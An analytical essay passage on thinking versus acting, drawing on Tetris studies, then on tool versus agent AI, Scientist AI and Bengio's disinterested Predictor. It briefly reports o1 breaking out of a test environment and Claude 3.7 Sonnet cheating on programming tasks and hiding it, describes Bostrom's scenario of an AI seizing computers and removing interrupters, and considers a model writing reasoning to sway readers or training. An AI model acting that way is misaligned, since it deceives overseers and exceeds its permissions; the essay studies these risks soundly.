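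Players also seem to turn pieces to avoid having to imagine them turned. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that a quarter turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the head but only about 100 on the screen, plus perhaps 200 to choose the key. The estimate for mental turning comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. It is probably too high, because it includes the time to look at the shapes and press a button. The average times in the pilot lay between about 0.6 and 1.3 seconds and rose steadily as the difference in orientation went from 0 to 180 degrees. Each quarter turn therefore added at most about 350 milliseconds, which is not much longer than a turn on the screen. Turning the piece on the screen would still save the player the effort of holding an image in mind.

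In the study's clearest epistemic action, which doesn't depend on these timings, players moved the piece to the wall and back before dropping it. They did this before about 1% of drops, and more often when the piece had further to fall, with an average drop of 19 to 20 squares after the detour and 13 to 16 otherwise. Kirsh and Maglio think the players were counting columns from the wall to check that the piece was lined up. The detour takes the piece away from its target, so it is hard to see as a step towards placing the piece.

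Kirsh and Maglio also believe that better players perform more epistemic actions. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, dispute this based on 173 games by 59 players, some of whom appear to have been far more skilled than those in the earlier work. Among players who scored over 100,000 points, nobody moved pieces to a wall and back more than 2% of the time. One player scored over a million points in a game of 1,281 pieces without ever doing it. Some apparent detours may also have been changes of mind, which look the same in a record of keystrokes. However, their version of the game showed each piece whole from the start, so players had no reason to turn one early to see what it was.

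Destefano and colleagues suggest that people choose between working something out in their heads and finding it on the screen by comparing the time and effort involved, with no preference for either. As players practise, their mental steps get faster and the extra keystrokes stop being worthwhile. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland defend the extra turns in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*. These turns may help by priming the player's memory. Both sides treat a keystroke and a mental step as alternative ways of doing the same job.

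A model that sends 7 × 17 to a calculator while thinking is doing something similar. The request goes to another program, but it helps only if the model uses the result. We can distinguish acting on the world from acting on one's thoughts by imagining that everything the agent will later decide is already fixed, and asking whether the step would still be worth taking. Turning a Tetris piece so that it drops into a gap would still be worthwhile. Turning it to see whether it fits would not, and neither would asking the calculator or checking 119.

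Some mental actions pass this test as well. Someone who counts sheep to fall asleep isn't trying to make a better decision, and the counting would help her even if all her later decisions were fixed.

The test seems to mark a difference in kind between two functions that a step can have. But inner and outward steps can each have either function, and Kirsh and Maglio point out that a single rotation of a Tetris piece can have both.

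### Taking back a mistake

Whether a mistake can be undone doesn't reliably distinguish acting on one's thoughts from acting on the world. A person who has listed 119 as prime can cross it off, and a person who has demolished the wrong house can't put it back, but many outward mistakes are easy to correct. A Tetris player who turns a piece too far needs only one to three more turns, which take between 75 and 750 milliseconds. Some thoughts can't be undone either, since a reader who guesses the murderer halfway through a novel can't go back to not having guessed. The primes model strikes 119 off its list by adding a sentence, so the original mistake stays in the text that it continues from.

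Thinking also takes time. If someone is still deciding whether to bid for a clock when the auction closes, she loses it just as she would if she had decided not to bid, even though she has done nothing outside her own head. In Tetris this happens on a small scale with every piece. A piece falls one square every 100 to 200 milliseconds, so during a second of thought it falls through five to ten of the thirty rows.

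Anyone with a deadline who keeps thinking is also deciding not to act yet. The primes question has no deadline, so the steps in answering it look more detached from the world than thinking usually is. Most thoughts are still easier to take back than most outward acts, though this is a difference of degree.

### Other people

Other people sometimes obstruct outward acts, as when an opponent blocks a chess move or an owner locks a door, but nobody obstructs a division done in one's head. Most outward acts, however, meet no opposition either. Kirsh and Maglio note that Tetris, for example, has no other agents to change what happens when the player presses the key that turns a piece.

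Other people can also interfere with thinking that leaves a trace they can reach. Somebody could change the address in Otto's notebook to 51st Street. A colleague who overhears someone working out a sum aloud can point out a mistake before the speaker has finished. A developer who reads a model's chain of thought can stop the model partway through.

If a developer uses a model's reasoning text to train a second model by distillation, the sentence "119 is worth checking" may make the second model more likely to check its own lists. This would be a lasting effect outside the first model, even though the first model may only have been trying to count primes. If the developer had deleted the text, the first model would have done exactly the same thing without this effect. So whether a thought affects other agents, or meets resistance from them, depends on how the thinker is connected to them.

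But a model might write that 119 is worth checking in order to make a reader trust its answer more, or because it expects later training to copy the sentence. The words might be the same as before, but the model now chooses them for their effect on a reader or another model. They would serve that purpose even if its answer were already fixed, so by the test for borrowed worth, writing them is an attempt to change something outside the model and no longer just a way of thinking about primes.

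The text alone might not show which of these the model is doing. An experiment could keep the problem the same and vary whether the model has reason to think anyone will read or reuse its reasoning. If the model includes a check only to get the total right, this change shouldn't affect the check.

### Knowing about the world

How much someone needs to know about the world depends on the question she is trying to answer, not on the fact that she is thinking. Someone who counts primes needs to know some arithmetic but nothing about doors or servers. Someone who plans a route in her head has to know the streets, and a bidder has to know when the auction closes.

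Acting on the world can even require less knowledge than the thinking it replaces. A Tetris player who turns a piece on the screen doesn't have to predict how it will look. Kirsh and Maglio observe that beginners at chess find it easier to see possible replies if they physically move a piece than if they imagine moving it. People most need an accurate picture of the world when they predict what would happen instead of trying it.

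In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how 19 language models chose between reasoning and acting while trying to fix real problems reported in software projects. At each turn, a model could run a command and see what happened or reason about what would happen. The paper defines overthinking as relying too much on such reasoning and failing to seek or use feedback.

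Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each attempt, without being told whether the fix had worked, and scored it for overthinking from 0 to 10. An attempt got a high score if the model planned at length and did little, issued several commands that depended on each other without waiting for results, or declared the task finished without testing its work. Four human experts scored 20 of the records, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

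Models with higher scores fixed fewer problems. Reasoning models scored an average of 3.5, and other models 2.2. This suggests that thinking and acting compete as options within one policy, since a model that spends its turn imagining the result of a test isn't running the test. Even if its reasoning is sound, a wrong assumption about the software can lead to further mistakes that only feedback would reveal.

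"Overthinking" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the score measures a preference for prediction over feedback and not the amount of thinking. The results for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 illustrate the difference:

| How o1 ran | Average overthinking score | Problems fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low reasoning effort | 2.77 | 21.0% |
| High reasoning effort | 2.43 | 29.1% |
| High reasoning effort, with built-in support for calling tools | 1.05 | 47.7% |

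With high effort, o1 reasoned more but got a slightly lower overthinking score. More reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily reduce interaction, and it may sometimes lead a model to run a test. The scores are based only on what o1 visibly did, because the records of its attempts didn't include its hidden reasoning.

The comparison between models can't establish causation either. A model that keeps failing may fall back on planning, as Cuadron and colleagues suspect small models do. Pairs of attempts by o1 at the same problem provide somewhat better evidence. With o1 set to low effort, choosing the attempt with the lower overthinking score raised the share of problems fixed from 21.0% to 27.3%. Differences in ability between models can't explain this gain, since both attempts came from the same model, but Claude, which scored the attempts, may have been responding to other signs that an attempt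 was going badly.

The models in this study, from the generation of o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Developers increasingly train models on long sequences of tool use, so current models may balance prediction and feedback differently. But whenever they can run a test, they still have to choose between running it and continuing to reason about it. How much a thinker needs to know about the world depends on the problem and on how much she can find out by looking, so this too is a difference of degree.

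### Where the agent ends

In many AI systems, a designer decides what is inside the agent and what is outside. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical agent as a trained language model surrounded by an ordinary program, called the runtime. The model produces text, and the runtime turns it into actions by running tools. The runtime may also store the agent's memory, enforce its permissions, and determine when it retries or stops. The paper names the boundary between model and runtime the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division between mind and body, but "not as a metaphysical claim", and treats its location as a design decision.

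This decision can affect who directs the reasoning. If the runtime cuts the primes model off after 500 tokens, the model hasn't chosen to stop, although we could say the whole system has. If the developer removes the limit and trains the model to end its own thinking, the model's policy chooses when to stop. Similarly, a developer can connect the model to a calculator or train it to divide without one. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, control is already moving into models as developers train them on the results of using tools, and companies may sell the model and runtime as a single product that hides the boundary from users.

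A boundary can be the basis of a difference in kind even if a designer can move it. An architect can choose where to put the outer wall of a house, but standing inside still differs from standing in the rain. We have to ask what changes when someone moves the boundary.

We can count Otto's notebook as part of Otto, or the runtime as part of the agent, without changing anything that happens. If this redescription alone turns an outward act into a thought, then "outward" and "inner" don't name two kinds of step.

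In other cases, moving the boundary changes what the model's output is connected to. By unplugging a cable, a designer can ensure that a command that would have opened a valve at a chemical plant is only printed on a screen, which can determine whether anyone gets hurt. But the model may produce the command in the same way and for the same reason in both cases, so the difference lies in what happens to the output.

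*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports that apparently trivial changes to the runtime, such as how it formats the text it gives the model, can substantially alter what the same model does. So a designer who moves a calculator outside the model can't assume that the rest of its reasoning will stay the same. This sensitivity to the runtime is a reason to test the whole system again after such a change, but it doesn't make thoughts different in kind from outward acts.

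Some steps are worth taking because they lead to a better decision or answer, and others because they change something else. This difference doesn't depend on where one draws the boundary between the thinker and the world. The Tetris player's detour and the request to the calculator belong to the first group, along with ordinary thinking. Counting sheep and a check that a model writes to impress its reader belong to the second, along with acts like turning a piece to fit a gap.

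This distinction doesn't separate harmless steps from harmful ones. A request to find out whether a very large number is prime is epistemic, but it can still tie up a shared server for an hour and keep other users from using it.

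## What follows for AI systems meant only to answer questions

A designer who worries about a model's requests to a shared server can disconnect the model. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed more generally that advanced AI could work as a "tool" that gives people information and leaves every external action to them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern traces the idea to 2011 and argues that agents will outcompete such tools.

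### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's model for such a system is Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky says Google Maps isn't trying to maximize anything, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that share a first step, calculating which action A would maximize some quantity P, given the data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. Programmers can make a program explain A instead of carrying it out if they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky says is possible in most or all modern software. A tool could still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong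 option first, but he sees no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

This treats the calculation as a single step, but for a hard question the calculation includes many choices about how to direct the reasoning. Much of Gwern's reply is about such choices.

### Why agents might give better answers

Part of the reply is commercial. People want a task done more than they want to be told how to do it. Waiting for a person's approval also slows a system down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. Firms that remove the person will therefore outcompete firms that don't.

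Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system gets more from the same resources if it can choose what to compute, on which data and for how long. Suppose a material melts between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find its melting point to the nearest degree. If the system can choose each temperature to test, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in about ten tests, whereas with random temperatures it will need something like a thousand. Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern.

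It sorts such choices into levels. The last column of the table is an addition, and gives what each choice directly affects.

| Level | What the system might choose | What the choice affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to continue, what to look up | The answer, the machine's time and any outside source it consults |
| Training | How large a correction to make after an error | The system's own parameters |
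| Data | Which examples to learn from or ask for | The parameters, and whoever supplies new examples |
| Design | How many layers to have, which training settings to use | The next version of the system |
| Environment | Which experiment to run or move to try | The world |

Several of these choices happen within a single computation. Attention lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. A network with variable computing time can continue longer on hard problems and stop early on easy ones. As in the theory of metareasoning, its designers have to penalise each extra round of computation, and the size of the penalty depends on the cost of chips and how useful the answers are. A network can also build up a memory for the problem at hand, or choose which of its specialised parts to use.

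Much of the research that the essay cites on these choices dates from 2016 and 2017, but the essay has held up well on this point. Reasoning models now make many of these choices in writing, as when the primes model uses extra computation on 119 but not on 113.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, which makes it a tool, so having more options doesn't make it worse. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also doesn't establish how much the agent gains when acting does help, or which actions produce the gain.

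That last gap matters for safety because most of the internal actions, such as adjusting a learning rate or going back over 119, seem harmless. Karnofsky could accept all of them and still call the system a tool, since Google Maps also has to select which routes to search. The essay makes a good case that pressure for intelligence is pressure for agency, but its sense of "agency" includes paying attention. Showing that the same pressure produces systems with aims in the world requires a further argument.

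### The argument from hard questions to action

Gwern quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that software searching for a solution might first plan the search, including how to use its computing resources. If the software is capable enough, it might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it.

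A general version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Answering hard questions well requires a system to direct its reasoning.
2. Directing one's reasoning is goal-directed.
3. The ability or disposition to pursue goals in reasoning carries over to states outside the thinker.
4. So a capable question-answerer is an agent in the world, or easily becomes one.

A question-answering system that directs its own reasoning already has aims in the world if its disposition to pursue goals carries over from reasoning to outside action. If only the ability carries over, the system would be good at acting once somebody gave it a goal and the means to pursue it.

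The claim that hard questions require directed reasoning has good support. Even small problems can have too many possible states to plan for in advance, and a network may need intermediate steps just to add five numbers. A fixed routine can replace choices about how to reason when the task is to find small primes, for example by dividing every candidate by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, but it is impractical for a long proof, where the possible next steps multiply. A designer could instead write a separate program to direct the reasoning. The system as a whole would still direct its reasoning, but people could read the program's rules.

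The evidence that this steering is goal-directed is weaker, since the results of experiments that change the stakes fit a habit somewhat better than a goal. This may matter less for safety than it seems, because a reflex to look for more evidence whenever an answer looks doubtful could overload a server as easily as a plan could. But a goal adds flexibility, so if an administrator blocks the server, a model with the goal of getting the evidence may find another way, while a model with only a reflex may just repeat the request.

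The claim that goal pursuit carries over from reasoning to action in the world is the hardest to assess. Two facts support it: planning, noticing mistakes and changing course are useful for almost any goal, and a language model uses one policy to produce both thoughts and commands. But a system may check its reasoning only to get the answer right. A chess program, for example, searches well and manages its clock without trying to stop anyone from unplugging it.

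The chess program is a limited comparison because it has no information about being unplugged. A system that answers questions about computers and people might work out that more computing time would improve its answer and that somebody else controls the computers. But it would also have to be willing to pursue the right answer by trying to get that computing time, and reasoning well about primes doesn't imply that it would be.

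### Evidence on whether it carries over

Researchers could test the transfer premise by training a model with rewards on mathematics or code alone, then observing its behavior when its outputs have external effects. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test for ability. The paper mainly covers training on puzzles, but one of its comparison models had reinforcement learning only on mathematics. That model started from Qwen3-4B-Base and received 100 updates, each based on eight attempts at each of 64 problems.

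They then tested the models, without further training, in two simulations. In ALFWorld, a model carries out household tasks in a world described in text. In WebShop, it looks for a product that meets a customer's requirements and buys it.

| Reinforcement learning | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop score, with partial credit | WebShop tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.34% | 8.33% | 0.93% |
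| Mathematics | 11.64% | 21.79% | 0.47% |
| Mathematics and puzzles, rewarded at the end | 11.04% | 32.76% | 0.60% |
| Mathematics and puzzles, rewarded for each move | 16.12% | 42.01% | 1.33% |

Training on mathematics raised the model's success rate on household tasks almost ninefold, though it still failed about 88% of them. On shopping tasks, the model earned more partial credit but didn't complete more purchases. Adding puzzles such as Sokoban and Minesweeper to the training, with a reward only at the end, made no clear difference to success on the household tasks, even though these puzzles involve acting in an environment.

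Some of the improvement may come from learning to respond in a usable format. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored only 7% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions where guessing would give 25%. A model that often fails to give a recognisable answer will probably also fail to give recognisable commands.

Other evidence suggests that the ability doesn't carry over easily. Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that worked reasoning in a model's early training wasn't enough for strong performance as an agent, and that adding examples of tool use helped. *VerlTool* (2025) reports that without a suitable reward, a model learning to reason about images stopped using its tools within a few steps of reinforcement learning. This counts against the idea that rewards generally make models more active. Even practice at acting may not transfer. When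 Yuan and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model on customer service for airlines and shops, its success on telecom tasks fell from 20.2% to 13.5%.

The more positive results come from models that already act. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics and report that it also did well at tasks with other tools. The model could run Python programs during training, so the result concerns transfer from one kind of tool use to another.

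Both simulations give the model a task and measure whether it succeeds, not what it is disposed to do. A model that has become better at household tasks isn't necessarily more inclined to do things that nobody asked for.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming problems and, according to users, sometimes hid this. Both are good examples of models doing things their users didn't want, but both models were working in settings where they could act, and neither case compares a model before and after training on reasoning alone. The claim that a disposition carries over from reasoning to acting in the world therefore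 seems to lack a direct test.

Such a test could use three copies of one base model. Researchers would give the first no further training, train the second with rewards on mathematics without tools, and train the third on tasks with tools. Each copy would then answer questions on a simulated computer, where it could gain time by stopping another user's job without permission. They would first check that each copy can stop a job when told to, then count how often it does so unasked. If the copy trained on mathematics stopped jobs unasked more often than the first copy, and mainly when extra time would improve its answer, that would be evidence for the transfer premise.

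### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a design called Scientist AI, which is meant to answer hard questions without being an agent. The paper distinguishes three pillars of agency:

- Intelligence is having knowledge and being able to reason with it.
- Affordances are the things a system can do to change the world.
- Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal.

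A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier trained only to fit its data is not goal-directed because it has no preference, but it does have one if its developers give one class twice as much weight as another.

The paper argues that dangerous agency requires all three pillars, so removing any one should prevent it. Because each comes in degrees, the design restricts both affordances and goal-directedness. The system's world model would propose theories that explain the data, and its inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. The system could only report these probabilities.

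But a Scientist AI would still have to choose its inferences. For difficult questions, the paper suggests letting it deliberate for a variable time and training it to look for short explanations that reduce its uncertainty about the answer. It would then select explanations for their effect on that uncertainty, much as a goal-directed reasoner would select the check on 119. The paper's definitions count this as intelligence because it involves no preference about the environment. So a Scientist AI could direct its reasoning towards a goal in the same sense as that reasoner, and its safety depends on preventing it from also pursuing goals in the world.

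The design is meant to keep a question-answering system from pursuing goals in the world. Its training objective depends on fixed data, so the system can't improve its score by changing the world. If developers instead rewarded it for the long-term accuracy of its forecasts, it could gain by making the world more predictable. The design would also start the system afresh with each question, without any memory in which to keep a plan.

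Self-fulfilling forecasts are a further problem. If forecasting a bank run would cause one and forecasting calm would prevent it, either forecast would be accurate, and a system that chose between them would be choosing whether the run happens. The paper proposes asking instead what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

The paper also considers whether a theory could contain a hidden agenda. The paper favours simple theories, so adding ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal makes a theory 1,024 times less probable before any evidence is considered. Scheming would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. However, the penalty for length applies to the theories, not to the networks that propose and use them. If those networks are already good at finding means to an end, they might need little extra computation to pursue a different end. The paper acknowledges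 that the problem needs more research.

### Separating the thinker from the judge

A later paper by an overlapping group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides the reasoning between two components. An Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, and a Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. For the primes question, the Explainer might propose "119 is divisible by 7", and the Predictor should give this a probability close to 1. The system averages over several proposals to reach its answer. A learned component therefore still determines what the system reasons about next, though it doesn't evaluate its own proposals.

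Any agency the system needs, such as for creative thought, goes into a Scaffold, a program whose rules people can inspect. The Scaffold also withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. If several self-fulfilling forecasts are consistent, the Scaffold has to choose between them by written criteria. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a procedure for this choice that leaves no discretion.

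Bengio and colleagues require that training never favour a Predictor for the effects its predictions have when people use them. Google Maps may not meet this standard. Gwern suspects that Google constantly adjusts it to increase usage. If so, the process that shapes it has a goal even if the route finder doesn't.

They then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

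$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group and training can multiply the share by at most 1,000 (both figures are invented), the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

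The bound is reassuring only if both numbers are small. The paper argues that they are, but does not measure them. It argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training contains no signal that favours harm. The transfer premise matters for $C_{\text{bad}}$ because, if learning to reason well tended to give a network aims in the world, training for accuracy could favour dangerous Predictors without rewarding harm.

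Bengio and colleagues discuss the possibility of an "inner optimizer", an unplanned goal-seeking process inside the network. They argue that it would have to show up in the explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which the training objective penalizes. This is a reasonable answer for the questions that training covers, but training can sample only some of the possible questions, and errors confined to the others might escape the penalty.

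### Adding the second step back

Even if a Scientist AI worked as intended, a user could turn it into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a user who repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has another program do it, and includes the results in the next question. In Karnofsky's terms, this replaces explaining an action with executing it.

The loop needs good answers about what to do next, but it doesn't matter why the system reasons as it does. The user supplies the goal and the other program supplies the means, so the loop would work even if the system did all its checking out of habit. The claim that a capable question-answering system "easily becomes" an agent therefore doesn't depend on whether directing one's own reasoning is goal-directed.

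Developers could use a second copy of the system to refuse dangerous questions. But someone who wants an agent may be able to remove this guardrail, and according to the paper, security measures and laws are also needed. Bengio and colleagues likewise say their guarantees don't extend to agents that people build on top of the Predictor.
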